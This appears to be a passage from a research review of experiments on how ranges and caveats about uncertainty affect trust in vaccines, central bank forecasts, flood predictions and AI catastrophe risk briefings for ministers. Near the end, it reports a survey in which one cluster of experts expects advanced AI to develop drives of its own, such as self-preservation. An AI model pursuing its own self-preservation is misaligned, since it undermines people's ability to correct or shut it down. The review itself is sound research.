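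*Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, compares the benefit of publishing a range to insurance. The source may lose some trust when it publishes the range, and it benefits only if the estimate turns out badly. A study that ends after people first read the estimate can measure only the initial loss. To measure both effects, researchers have to ask people to rate their trust after reading the estimate and again after hearing the bad news.

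### Vaccine claims that turned out wrong

Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes* (2024), had 800 people read a fictitious statement from a public health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. There were four versions of the statement:

- no mention of uncertainty
- uncertainty without a reason
- uncertainty because few people had received the vaccine so far
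- uncertainty because the authority could not account for all the patients

All participants then learned that new data did show a link. They rated the authority's trustworthiness before and after this news, and those who had read about uncertainty at the start lost less trust. Giving a reason for the uncertainty did not appear to harm trust.

In Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), Charlotte Dries suggests that people who know from the start that evidence can change are less likely to take a change as a sign of incompetence or dishonesty. She would not conclude from the study that more openness would have preserved trust during the pandemic, because its setup was artificial and its participants were mostly young and educated.

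Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, ran a similar test with numbers. In November 2020, 328 British adults imagined hearing a government representative announce a vaccine. Half heard that it was "60% effective", and half that it was "between 50% and 70% effective". All of them then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40%. The table shows how much higher the ratings were among those who had heard the uncertain announcement:

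| Advantage of the uncertain announcement (*d*) | Before the bad news | After the bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the representative | about 0 | 0.34 |
| Confidence in the representative | about 0 | 0.38 |
| Perceived effectiveness of the vaccine | about 0 | 0.22 |
| Intention to get the vaccine | about 0 | 0.20 |

Acknowledging uncertainty in the announcement did not detectably lower trust at first, and it modestly reduced the loss of trust after the forecast failed. This benefit was larger for trust in the representative than for trust in the vaccine, although the last figure in the table could be due to chance. Batteux and colleagues cite an investment experiment with a similar pattern, in which people thought less of forecasters who had not acknowledged uncertainty, but did not withdraw their money.

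The range may not explain the whole effect. The representative who said "60%" also promised "a very good chance that it will work for you" and an end to restrictions. The one who gave the range explained that the data did not allow more precision, and only hoped that restrictions might end. People may have been reacting to the broken promises rather than the lack of a range. A fairer comparison would use the same message for both representatives and change only the estimate.

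In December 2020, Stedtnitz and colleagues gave 2,165 British adults an estimate of either the effectiveness or the safety of a hypothetical vaccine. Some saw only the estimate, some also saw a range, and some saw the range with an explanation. Later in the survey, the researchers gave participants the true figure, which was at the bad end of the range.

Giving a range did not reduce people's intention to get the vaccine. The only significant drawback was that people who read the explained range thought the vaccine slightly less safe, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. After the update on effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to get the vaccine than those who had not. The result for safety was similar but not quite significant. Those who had seen a range were also more likely to say that they had expected the new figure.

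However, the two groups differed little in how effective or safe they thought the vaccine was after the update, which makes sense because everyone then had the same new figure. It is therefore unclear why their intentions to be vaccinated differed. The range may have preserved trust in the manufacturer, but the researchers did not ask about that. Part of the gap may also have existed before the bad news, since people who saw a range were, if anything, already slightly more willing to be vaccinated.

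### A central bank that misses its forecast

Inflation forecasts are often wrong, so a central bank may often benefit from having stated its uncertainty. Some banks use a *fan chart*, which surrounds the central forecast with shaded bands for less likely outcomes. In 2024 a review by Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, recommended that the Bank of England drop its fan charts. In the Bank of England working paper *Anchors aweigh?* (2026), McMahon, Naylor and colleagues tested what the charts achieve.

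Researchers first showed six kinds of chart to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, such as central bank staff and financial journalists. Members of the public found a single line easiest to understand, rating it 4.9 out of 7, followed by the fan chart at 4.1. A speedometer-style dial came last at 3.3, and experts disliked it too. About 80% of the public participants could identify the central forecast from any of the charts.

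The charts differed much more in how well they conveyed uncertainty. About half of the public could work out from a fan chart how likely inflation was to lie between two given values. The figure was 42% for both the speedometer and a box-and-whisker plot, and 17% for a plain range, which marked only a 99% band. Among experts, about 80% could do this with the fan chart.

Only half of the public recognised that they could not judge the uncertainty from a single line, and the other half thought there was little uncertainty. Many people also misread the dot plot, in which each of nine dots was one forecaster's best guess. The plot shows disagreement among forecasters, but most members of the public treated the dots as a range of possible outcomes and used them to give a specific probability.

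The second part of the study followed people through a forecast and its failure, in 1,600 runs with two runs per participant. Each run had four stages:

1. Participants saw 12 years of inflation in an imaginary economy, along with the central bank's past forecasts, and predicted inflation for the next three years.
2. They saw the bank's new forecast, as either a single line or a fan chart, and could revise their own.
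3. They learned the first year's inflation, which differed from the bank's forecast by a randomly chosen amount.
4. They saw the bank's updated forecast in the same format as before.

Participants earned more for accurate predictions, and the bank's forecast was always the best possible given what was known. McMahon and colleagues therefore measured how close people's third-year predictions were to the bank's forecast. At the first stage, 65% of predictions were within half a percentage point of it. This share rose to 90% when people saw the forecast, fell back to 65% after the miss, and recovered to 84% after the update.

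The fan chart changed the average distance from the best forecast as follows, where a minus sign means that people stayed closer to it:

| Stage | Effect of the fan chart (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Before the miss | +0.03 |
| After a miss of any kind | −0.01 (not significant) |
| After an "unlucky" miss | −0.05 |
| After a large unlucky miss | −0.12 |
| After a large unlucky miss upwards | −0.25 |
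| After the update that followed a large unlucky miss upwards | −0.04 (not significant) |

An "unlucky" miss moved inflation away from the bank's forecast for the third year, making that forecast look worse. McMahon and colleagues conclude that the fan chart's protection is worth around five times what the bank gives up for it. But they are comparing a loss that the bank always bears with the benefit after the worst kind of miss. Based on the figures in the table, the benefit would equal the loss if about one miss in eight were of that kind and the chart made no difference after the others.

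Averaged over all the misses in the experiment, the fan chart kept people only 0.01 points closer to the best forecast. That gain could easily be due to chance, and it was smaller than the 0.03-point loss the chart had caused earlier. The bank's update then removed most of the benefit that remained after the worst misses. Fan charts may do better outside the experiment, because people who lose faith in a central bank may never look at its next forecast, while these participants had a financial reason to look. The study also measured the bank's influence rather than trust in it, and people may follow a forecaster they distrust if they have no better guide.

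### Judging a range after the outcome

A forecaster can keep people's trust by giving a range wide enough to include the outcome. In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) ran five experiments on how people judge range forecasts once the outcome is known. In one, 248 Americans read two predictions of how far a flood would spread from a river. Geologist A gave a 50% probability that it would reach 4 to 7 km, and Geologist B gave a 90% probability that it would reach 2 to 9 km.

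Forecast A gave a 50% chance that the flood's distance would fall within a narrow range, and forecast B gave a 90% chance for a wider range. The two forecasts are almost the same, because if A's uncertainty follows a bell curve, A also implies a 90% chance of a distance between about 1.8 and 9.2 km. But when the flood reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, which was always outside A's range and within B's, participants rated B's correctness 6.06 out of 7 on average and A's only 3.17, even though A had left a 50% chance of a distance outside its range.

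In another experiment, some Norwegian students read that a flood would reach 5 to 7 km, most likely 6, and others read that it would reach 2 to 8 km, most likely 5. When it reached 8 km, the students judged the wide forecast, which included that distance, more correct, although its best estimate was further off. More numerate students distinguished even more sharply between forecasts whose range included the outcome and those whose range did not.

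In a study of 180 students, one hydrologist predicted that a lake would rise by 40 cm and another predicted a rise of 20 to 60 cm. Ratings of the second hydrologist's expertise and trustworthiness were about the same whether the lake rose by 40, 50 or 60 cm, and dropped only at 70 cm. Ratings of the first were higher when the rise was exactly 40 cm, but fell as the rise got further from 40 cm. Averaged over the four outcomes, neither hydrologist was rated higher than the other.

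Forecasters can do even better by not stating a limit. When a hydrologist said the water "can" rise by an amount that participants took to be 60 cm, participants still considered the statement fairly correct after the water rose 70 cm. "Can" allows for the highest value without ruling out anything above it.

### Ranges that narrow or widen

Forecasters often revise a range before anyone knows the outcome. *Trusting an uncertain forecaster*, by Løhre, Teigen and Hohle, described a fictional climate scientist who published one range in 2001 and another in 2014. People shown the same 2014 range trusted the scientist more if it was narrower than the 2001 range, and were more likely to think that climate prediction was improving.

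In a second experiment, each revision moved only one end of the range. Lowering the lower end reduced trust but raising the upper end did not, perhaps because people took a higher upper end as a sign of greater danger rather than an admission of ignorance. The difference in trust between these two revisions narrowly missed statistical significance, and narrowing a range did not increase trust overall this time.

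If the first result is reliable, it gives scientists a bad incentive. They sometimes discover that they understand a process less well than they thought, and an honest revision then has to widen the range. A scientist who expects to revise a forecast would look better by starting with a range that is too wide and narrowing it later, even without learning anything in between.

### Honesty or width

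Two of the vaccine experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty can protect trust even when the estimate proves wrong. If ranges protected trust only when they included the outcome, forecasters would have a reason to make them too wide. In Batteux and colleagues' study, the true figure was 40%, and readers given a range of 50 to 70% lost less trust than readers given a single figure of 60%. The true figure was only 10 points below the range but 20 points below the single figure, so the range readers may have been forgiving a smaller error. In the study by Dries and colleagues, new data completely reversed the authority's claim, and admitting uncertainty still helped protect trust.

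The width of the fan chart also made no significant difference to how well it protected the central bank. McMahon and colleagues tested bands that covered 70% and 90% of possible outcomes, and concluded that acknowledging uncertainty matters more than stating its exact extent. Width did affect what people learned. When asked for limits that would "almost certainly" include the true value, most participants gave a range narrower than the middle half of past inflation outcomes. The 90% chart widened their ranges by about a tenth of the width of that middle half, while the 70% chart had no clear effect at first.

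Participants could not tell whether a source had reported its real uncertainty or hedged to avoid blame, because both would have produced the same text. These findings therefore don't show that people reward honesty itself, and a source that attaches the same caveat to everything might get the same protection without deserving it. Dries told Undark that the aim should be to make scientists more trustworthy rather than more trusted, because trust in an untrustworthy source is harmful.

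Padding a range does make the forecaster seem less certain when the forecast comes out. In the volcano version of Teigen and colleagues' experiment, as with the climate ranges, most participants (88%) thought the geologist with the narrower range was more certain. After the outcome was known, that geologist looked worse. Forecasters therefore have an incentive to make their ranges too narrow if they care most about their reputation on the day of publication, and too wide if they care most about it afterwards.

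Readers need a long record, not a single outcome, to detect that a forecaster's ranges are wider than the stated confidence warrants. Suppose one forecaster's "90%" ranges contain the truth 90% of the time, while a rival widens them until they contain it 99% of the time. One success is only 1.1 times as likely for the rival. If the forecasts are independent, the chance of 50 successes in a row is about 0.5% for the honest forecaster and 61% for the rival, so an unbroken record should make readers suspicious. Researchers could show people such records to test whether they become suspicious. They could also test how people react when told, after a miss, that one source had privately been much more certain than it had admitted.

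### When an unlikely event happens

A flood can stop at a distance within the forecast range, but an event given a 10 to 30% probability either happens or does not. Its outcome cannot fall within the range, so a range of probabilities should not give the protection that Teigen and colleagues found for ranges of distances.

Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested this kind of range in three experiments in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*. In the first, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast of the chance that lava would travel 3.5 km. Some read that this was "unlikely", and others that it had a "20% likelihood". They were then told that the lava had gone that far. The volcanologist lost credibility whatever the wording, but lost most after saying "unlikely" and least after giving the number alone. Putting the word before the number, as in "unlikely (20% likelihood)", also damaged credibility significantly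 more than giving the number alone.

Jenkins and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, so people are more surprised when it does. In earlier studies, participants saw a chart of possible outcomes and completed a sentence about what was "unlikely". They tended to choose a value beyond any shown on the chart. If people treat "unlikely" as close to impossible, a forecaster who uses it to mean a 20% chance will seem badly wrong the one time in five that the event happens.

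The second experiment, with 243 people and stories about a forest fire or a flood, added a range of 10 to 30%. The verbal forecast again lost the most credibility, while the range and the single number fared equally well. The third experiment compared 20% with ranges of 10 to 30% and 15 to 25%, and there were no significant differences. The wording had no consistent effect on behaviour. People were willing to pay more for home insurance after the event, whichever forecast they had read.

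The result for ranges is what probability theory predicts. Someone who averages a range of 10 to 30% gets 20%, so the event is equally surprising after a forecast of 10 to 30% and a forecast of 20%. However, Jenkins and colleagues cite an experiment by Dieckmann and colleagues that did find a difference. After a fictional terrorist attack, people considered a forecaster who had given a range more credible and less to blame than one who had given a single percentage. Perhaps people in that experiment remembered the top of the range as a warning, whereas 30% is too close to 20% to serve as one.

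### Probabilities that one outcome cannot test

People can reasonably lose some confidence in a forecaster when an event given a 20% chance happens. The event would have been three times as likely if the true probability had been 60%, so its occurrence is some evidence, though not proof, that 20% was too low.

When a risk is small, people learn more about the accuracy of an estimate if the event happens than if it doesn't. Suppose one engineer puts a dam's risk of failing within fifty years at 5% and another puts it at 1%. If the dam fails, that favours the first estimate by five to one, even though both engineers thought failure unlikely. If it survives, that favours the second by only 99 to 95, which is too little to settle the dispute. With 200 similar dams, the first engineer would expect ten failures and the second two, so fifty years of records would probably show which estimate was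 closer. Without comparable cases, people can judge the source only by other things, such as its record on different questions or its explanation of how it reached the number.

The insurance argument is also weaker for such risks. If an agency correctly estimates a 5% risk, there is a 95% chance that the event never happens and the agency doesn't need the protection that openness about uncertainty offers. But the agency may still revise its estimate, and the new estimate can fall inside the original range of probabilities, even though an outcome can't. If the engineer who said "5%, range 1 to 20%" later moves to 12%, readers can see that the first report allowed for the change.

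The closest test of this comes from the vaccine safety estimates in Stedtnitz and colleagues' study. The estimated chance of serious side effects rose from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, the top of the published range. Giving a range protected trust less here than it did for estimates of effectiveness. The researchers suspect that participants saw both risks as equally tiny. Even among people who had seen only the single figure, 36% said the tripled risk was what they had expected.

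## What the experiments show when pooled

Single experiments on stated uncertainty often produce conflicting results. A range lowered trust in scientists in Kreps and Kriner's study, raised it in the sea-level study by Howe and colleagues, and made little difference in most others. A *meta-analysis* combines results like these into an average that gives more weight to more precise studies. It can detect effects too small for most single studies to find, but opposite reactions may cancel out in the average.

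### Trust in the source

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies that compared trust in a source with and without a statement of uncertainty. It found no overall effect, and 23 of the studies had null results.

The count of 23 studies with no significant effect is weaker evidence than it sounds. If stating uncertainty lowered trust by 0.1 standard deviations, and every study had 200 people in each group, only about 17% of studies would find a significant effect. That is roughly five in 28, the same number that found one. The pooled average is better evidence because 28 studies of that size, taken together, would almost certainly detect a fall of 0.1.

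Five significant results are also more than one would expect if stating uncertainty never made a difference. Chance alone would usually produce one or two, and five or more only about one time in 85. Trust therefore probably changes in some settings, even if it doesn't change on average.

Many of the studies compared texts that differed in more than the statement of uncertainty. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), an account in a Polish online magazine about the media, 18 of the 28 control texts already contained words such as "about" or "maybe". In nine studies, the researchers also changed the complexity of the text or added unrelated information. Some control texts presented a finding as certain when they should only have left the uncertainty out.

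A study may miss a real loss of trust if its control text already hedges, because the two versions are then more alike. If the control text instead claims certainty, a fall in trust could mean either that readers dislike doubt or that they are impressed by confidence. An agency deciding whether to add a range to "5%" therefore needs a study that compares the range with a plain "5%" rather than "definitely 5%".

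Dries and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the seven studies that avoided these problems and again found no overall effect. This is reassuring, although seven studies could easily miss a small effect. Hedged control texts, such as the "about 17%" in the 12-country COVID-19 survey, may not have mattered much anyway. In other experiments, British readers did not find a number more uncertain when it came with "around" or "estimated".

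A more serious limitation is that 27 of the 28 studies used invented texts, and 15 named no specific communicator. People can judge an invented source only by what is on the page, but they may already trust or distrust a real health agency and know what it said last year.

A recent experiment tested the effect of real changes to the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The new version said that studies had "not ruled out" a contribution of infant vaccines to autism, and that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. BNITM, a German institute for tropical medicine, reports that the researchers showed different versions of the website to 2,989 American adults. Those who read the new version were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the CDC less. *Words matter*, from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP, reports that they also thought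 vaccines were riskier.

The CDC experiment does not isolate the effect of admitting uncertainty, because the new text also contradicted the scientific consensus and accused health authorities of ignoring evidence. But it is a reminder that a real agency could lose trust by expressing some kinds of doubt, even if invented sources on average do not.

Differences in measurement also make the studies hard to combine. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) identified 68 measures of uncertainty in 58 studies. If researchers measure uncertainty differently, it is hard to tell whether a text that didn't affect trust made readers feel uncertain.

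### Gaps in knowledge, disagreement and imprecision

The meta-analysis by Guo and colleagues covers more outcomes than trust. Its 43 articles contain 71 separate studies with nearly 63,000 participants. Guo and colleagues sorted the uncertainty into gaps in scientific knowledge, disagreement among experts, and *technical uncertainty*, which comes from imprecise methods and usually takes the form of a range or margin of error. They then pooled the effects on credibility, on attitudes (how favourably people view a treatment or technology, for instance) and on intentions to act. These are the effect sizes (*d*), with the number of studies in brackets:

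| | Credibility | Attitudes | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge | +0.09 (13) | −0.05 (6) | −0.07 (6) |
| Expert disagreement | −0.08 (12) | −0.12 (10) | −0.12 (11) |
| Technical uncertainty | −0.06 (23) | −0.15 (3) | +0.04 (3) |

Only three of these effects were statistically significant. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility, while disagreement and technical uncertainty each made attitudes less favourable. All three effects are tiny. The largest is about the same size as the fall in trust in the number caused by giving a range in the British news experiments.

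The result for technical uncertainty and attitudes also comes from only three studies. Disagreement has the same estimated effect on attitudes and intentions, but the estimate for intentions narrowly missed significance, which could wrongly suggest that disagreement affects only attitudes.

The evidence that gaps in knowledge and disagreement affect credibility differently is stronger than the evidence for either effect alone. The two estimates differ by 0.17, and by a rough calculation from their confidence intervals, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 70. People seem slightly more willing to forgive scientists for not knowing something than for contradicting each other. Guo and colleagues suggest that readers blame gaps in knowledge on the complexity of nature, which scientists cannot control, but did not test this.

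Stating uncertainty slightly lowered credibility on health topics (*d* = −0.08), but not on the environment or technology. It also lowered credibility in countries where people are less comfortable with uncertainty (−0.15), but not elsewhere (0.01). Most of the samples from those countries came from the survey by Kerr and colleagues, so this difference depends heavily on one study.

The category of technical uncertainty includes both ranges and caveats such as "it could be somewhat higher or lower", which had different effects in the British news experiments. Guo and colleagues also combined the credibility of the information with that of its source. Their estimate of −0.06 could therefore be an average of a larger loss of credibility from caveats and almost none from ranges, or of a larger loss for the information and almost none for its source.

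### Why the two meta-analyses agree

The two meta-analyses can both be right, even though one found no effect and the other found several. Dries and colleagues combined all kinds of uncertainty, and the effects on credibility that Guo and colleagues found would largely cancel out if combined, averaging −0.02 when weighted by the number of studies. Dries and colleagues looked for differences between subgroups and found none, but with only 28 studies they could easily have missed differences as small as those Guo and colleagues found.

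The negative effects that Guo and colleagues found were on attitudes, which Dries and colleagues did not pool. Someone can trust a doctor who says a drug might not work and still think less of the drug. That happened in *Navigating doubt* (2026), in which 946 Dutch participants imagined having a severe headache that existing medicines could not relieve. Some read that a new medicine would be effective. Others read that its effectiveness was uncertain because evidence was limited, experts disagreed or it depended on certain conditions.

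People who read about uncertainty expected the medicine to be less effective and were less willing to take it, but they did not find the message less credible. Their lower expectations were probably right, because a drug that may not work is worth less than one that will. But the control group read a promise that the medicine would work, so the experiment overstates what a company would lose by adding uncertainty to a more modest claim.

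### When the evidence fits what readers believe

An average near zero can also result from gains among some readers offsetting losses among others. In two experiments published in 2025, Dries and colleagues tested whether readers' response to uncertainty depends on how well the evidence fits their existing beliefs.

In the vaccine experiment, 601 Americans rated how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. They then read either that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, or that they were not. Some participants in each group also read that the evidence was uncertain, and why. The report of no link fitted the beliefs of people who thought the vaccines were safe, while the report of a link fitted the beliefs of those who thought they were dangerous.

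The weather experiment had the same design. Its 1,001 participants said whether they thought extreme weather had become more common in the United States since 1900, then read that hurricanes either had or had not become more frequent. The published regression results imply these effects of stating uncertainty, in standard deviations of trust:

| Trust in | Evidence fits poorly | Average fit | Evidence fits well |
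|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine information | +0.31 | −0.03 | −0.37 |
| Its source | +0.34 | +0.08 | −0.18 |
| Weather information | +0.42 | +0.02 | −0.38 |
| Its source | +0.53 | +0.12 | −0.29 |

"Poorly" and "well" here mean one standard deviation below and above the average fit. In the middle column, uncertainty hardly changed trust. In the columns on either side, uncertainty changed trust by about two to three and a half times as much as a range changed trust in the number in the British news experiments (−0.15), except for trust in the source of the vaccine information when the evidence fitted well.

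This may be because uncertainty makes unwelcome evidence seem less of a challenge and welcome evidence seem less supportive. In the weather experiment, participants also rated how consistent the text was with their beliefs, and these ratings followed the same pattern as trust. In the vaccine experiment, the pattern was clear only among people who read that there was no link. The weather experiment was larger and the pattern appeared with both texts, so it is less likely to come from one group, such as climate sceptics.

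Stating uncertainty made people's trust in the information depend less on their beliefs. In the weather experiment, people trusted the information much more when it suited their beliefs, but their trust hardly depended on those beliefs when the uncertainty was stated. In the vaccine experiment, stating uncertainty reduced this dependence by half or more.

Uncertainty sometimes influenced readers' beliefs even when it lowered their trust in the text. People who thought vaccines were safe put less trust in the report of no link if it mentioned uncertainty, but they were also more likely to believe afterwards that there was a link. Measuring trust alone would not have shown this effect on belief.

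The mix of beliefs in a sample could therefore change a study's result. If three quarters of an audience had beliefs that fit the weather information well and the rest had beliefs that fit it poorly, as defined in the table, stating uncertainty would lower average trust in the information by 0.18. If the proportions were reversed, it would raise average trust by 0.22.

These experiments expressed uncertainty in words, so they are only indirect evidence about ranges, but Dries and colleagues cite two studies in which ranges for climate projections had a similar effect. In one, Republicans in particular viewed climate scientists more favourably after seeing a 90% range instead of a single average. In the other, the range slightly raised trust among people who did not believe the world was warming, but not among those who did.

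Van der Bles and colleagues found no such effect of prior beliefs in their experiments. Dries and colleagues suggest that the texts used in those experiments were not controversial enough, since people's beliefs mostly had little effect on how much they trusted the figures in the first place.

### Tolerance of uncertainty

People also differ in how well they tolerate uncertainty. Strydhorst and Landrum (2026), in *Too sure or not sure enough*, showed Americans excerpts of journalism that described brain imaging either as full of uncertainty or as on the verge of reading minds. Among readers who knew a lot about science, trust in the writer seemed to depend on whether the writer's uncertainty matched the reader's tolerance for it.

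Strydhorst and Landrum describe that result as exploratory. Comparing many combinations of readers and texts will produce some patterns by chance, so researchers should test this one again. It does fit earlier experiments, cited by Dries and colleagues (2025), in which including scientific uncertainty made news more credible to people who wanted to hear about it and less credible to people who did not.

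But the Dutch headache experiment found no effect of intolerance of uncertainty, scientific literacy or health literacy. Perhaps tolerance of uncertainty matters more when people read a story about brain scans, which they can enjoy or dismiss, than when they read about a medicine they might need. Participants also judged different things, the writer in the brain-imaging experiment and the message in the headache experiment. There is only weak evidence that communicators should adjust how much uncertainty they admit to suit different personalities.

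### Whether people pass uncertain findings on

Readers who trust an uncertain finding may still not share it. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) analysed about 2.16 million Twitter posts about research. They scored how uncertain each post sounded on a seven-point scale, using a language model trained on texts that people had rated.

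When the same person wrote two posts, the one that was one standard deviation more uncertain received about 4% fewer retweets, after adjusting for length, emotional language and several other features. Without those adjustments, it received about 2% fewer. People whose posts were generally one standard deviation more uncertain also received about 10% fewer retweets than others, but they may have differed in many other ways.

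A 4% loss is small for one post, but it is larger than the 1.6% gain in retweets predicted by one standard deviation more moral and emotional language, which people associate with viral posts. The true effect of uncertainty could be larger, because the model's scores matched people's ratings only moderately well (a correlation of 0.42 in a test on 100 tweets). But confident posts may report more surprising or better-established findings, and people may share them for that reason.

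To test the effect of wording directly, the researchers had ChatGPT write certain and uncertain versions of ten of the posts. They showed 292 people five posts of each kind. People were less willing to share the uncertain posts (*d* = 0.22) and trusted them less (*d* = 0.39).

The certain posts often went beyond the original claims. One original post said a probiotic "may increase" amino acid absorption. The certain version said a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that it does, while the uncertain version said it "might potentially" do so. Participants did not see the original wording, so the experiment can't show whether uncertainty discouraged sharing or exaggeration encouraged it.

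None of this evidence comes from testing a range either. Still, an agency could keep its readers' trust but reach fewer people because fewer readers share its report. Those who do share it may leave out the uncertainty, which would leave the wider public with a point estimate.

### Where trust fell and where it held

Ranges have usually reduced trust less than caveats have, but the size of the difference varies widely. For trust in the number, the difference was about five times as large in the British online experiments as in the 12-country COVID-19 survey. A range is therefore the safer choice, though its benefit may be small.

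Both wordings also lowered trust in the number more than trust in the source, which helps explain why pooling only measures of trust in the source gives a null result.

Trust in the source did fall in some studies where the source had to give advice. In *Communicating diagnostic uncertainty reduces expectations* (2024), people trusted a doctor who was uncertain about a diagnosis less than one who was certain. A specific recommendation helped prevent this loss of trust, particularly a delayed prescription, which patients use only if they do not get better. Patients may accept that a doctor does not know what is wrong as long as the doctor knows what to do next. However, the comparison was with a doctor who was certain, so some of the loss may reflect the appeal of certainty.

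The effect of disagreement is harder to classify. In one experiment described in the 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues, people read about a possible link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. They found the source less credible when half the experts affirmed the link and half denied it than when all agreed that it was uncertain. But disagreement was no worse than limited evidence in the Dutch headache experiment, or in the British experiments that labelled the quality of evidence on COVID-19 deaths.

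The aluminium text presented two opposing camps, whereas the headache and COVID-19 texts only mentioned disagreement. A summary such as "experts disagree" may therefore do less harm than a description of who disagrees with whom, although it gives readers less information.

Trust may depend on who discloses the uncertainty, but the evidence is inconsistent. The 2019 review describes one study in which scientists and journalists seemed more trustworthy when the scientists behind a finding disclosed its limits. In another, trust in the medical profession was higher when unaffiliated researchers pointed out the limits.

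Kreps and Kriner's result remains an exception to the pattern for ranges. The meta-analyses cannot show whether the lack of a best estimate caused it, because neither compares ranges with and without one.

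## Predictions for AI risk ranges given to policymakers

No published experiment seems to have tested how the format of an AI risk estimate (a point, a range, a number with a confidence statement or a spread of expert opinion) affects people's trust or their support for a policy. Predictions about how ministers would respond are therefore extrapolated from research on other subjects, such as cancer, unemployment, sea level and hostage rescues.

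### Experiments on AI risk messages

The closest test is *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll by AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the chance again.

An argument that appealed to expert opinion, saying that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, did worse than any other at raising people's estimates. A reader of the post suggested this was because 5% was lower than many people's initial estimates, which had a median of 11% and an average of 24%. Someone who starts at 11% and gives the experts' figure half weight moves down to 8%, while a minister who starts at 1% and does the same moves up to 3%.

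Everyone who read that argument saw the same 5%, so the poll can't show how they would have responded to a range. The answers were also erratic. People rated a dummy argument about AI's contribution to music production as the third most compelling. They gave lower initial estimates when they chose from buttons, two of which covered risks below 5%, than when they used a slider or typed a number.

In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. The main round had no counterarguments, and 20% raised their estimates while 15% lowered them. A briefing that includes the sceptics' case may therefore lower perceived risk even if its numbers stay the same, although the first round was very small.

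*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test with 1,063 people that varied the subject of the message. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. If that also holds for ministers, the choice between a point and a range may matter less than whether they want to think about extinction at all.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed attendees before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Of those who had known little about AI risk, 60% raised their estimate of it afterwards and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered theirs. There was no control group, and the 89 people who completed both surveys had chosen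 to attend. Still, the difference suggests that a briefing would influence a minister new to the subject more than one who has followed the debate for years.

### Current estimates of an AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts on AI, which had 339 members when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, described it. In May and June 2026 the institute asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these median answers:

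| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A briefing that condensed the last column to "2 to 10%" would be misleading. The figures assume different speeds of AI progress, so the gap between them reflects how much the median expert thinks the risk depends on that speed, rather than imprecision or disagreement.

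The medians also don't show how far the experts disagree. Lohn's (2026) Georgetown University brief for policymakers, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of "concerned" participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Some individuals differ even more. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy estimates the risk at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero.

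Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and found two clusters of opinion. One cluster saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, so the survey doesn't show how common each view is. It does suggest that risk estimates differ because people disagree about what AI will be.

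A range of "0.1 to 25%" would therefore describe how much people's estimates differ. There may be nobody in either group who thinks both ends are reasonable, and a figure in the middle might match hardly anyone's opinion. Individual experts are also unsure. In a summary of the expert panel's forecasts about AI in general, Bazir reports that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variance. If so, roughly half of the uncertainty lay within the experts' own forecasts, though the share could be quite different for catastrophes.

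### A ministerial briefing in four wordings

Suppose a minister can either require AI companies now to pass a safety test before releasing their most capable models, or wait a year for further study. Such choices may well arise, since the median expert on the panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

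A government agency briefs the minister on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, using one of the four wordings from the dam example. The figures are invented, although 5% happens to match the panel's median for 2050 with rapid progress. These are the predicted effects, with the plain "5%" as the baseline for trust:

| Wording | Trust in the number | Trust in the source | Perceived risk | Act or delay |
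|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5%" | Baseline | Baseline, but vulnerable to a revision | Near 5%, if the minister accepts it | Depends on the cost of acting |
| "5%, range 1 to 20%" | Slightly lower | About the same | Higher, perhaps 10 to 14% | Somewhat readier to act |
| "5%, low confidence" | Modestly lower | Same or slightly lower | Could go either way | Readier to delay |
| "Experts' estimates run from 1 to 20%" | Lower | Lower for the experts, unclear for the agency | Depends on which expert the minister believes | Readier to delay |

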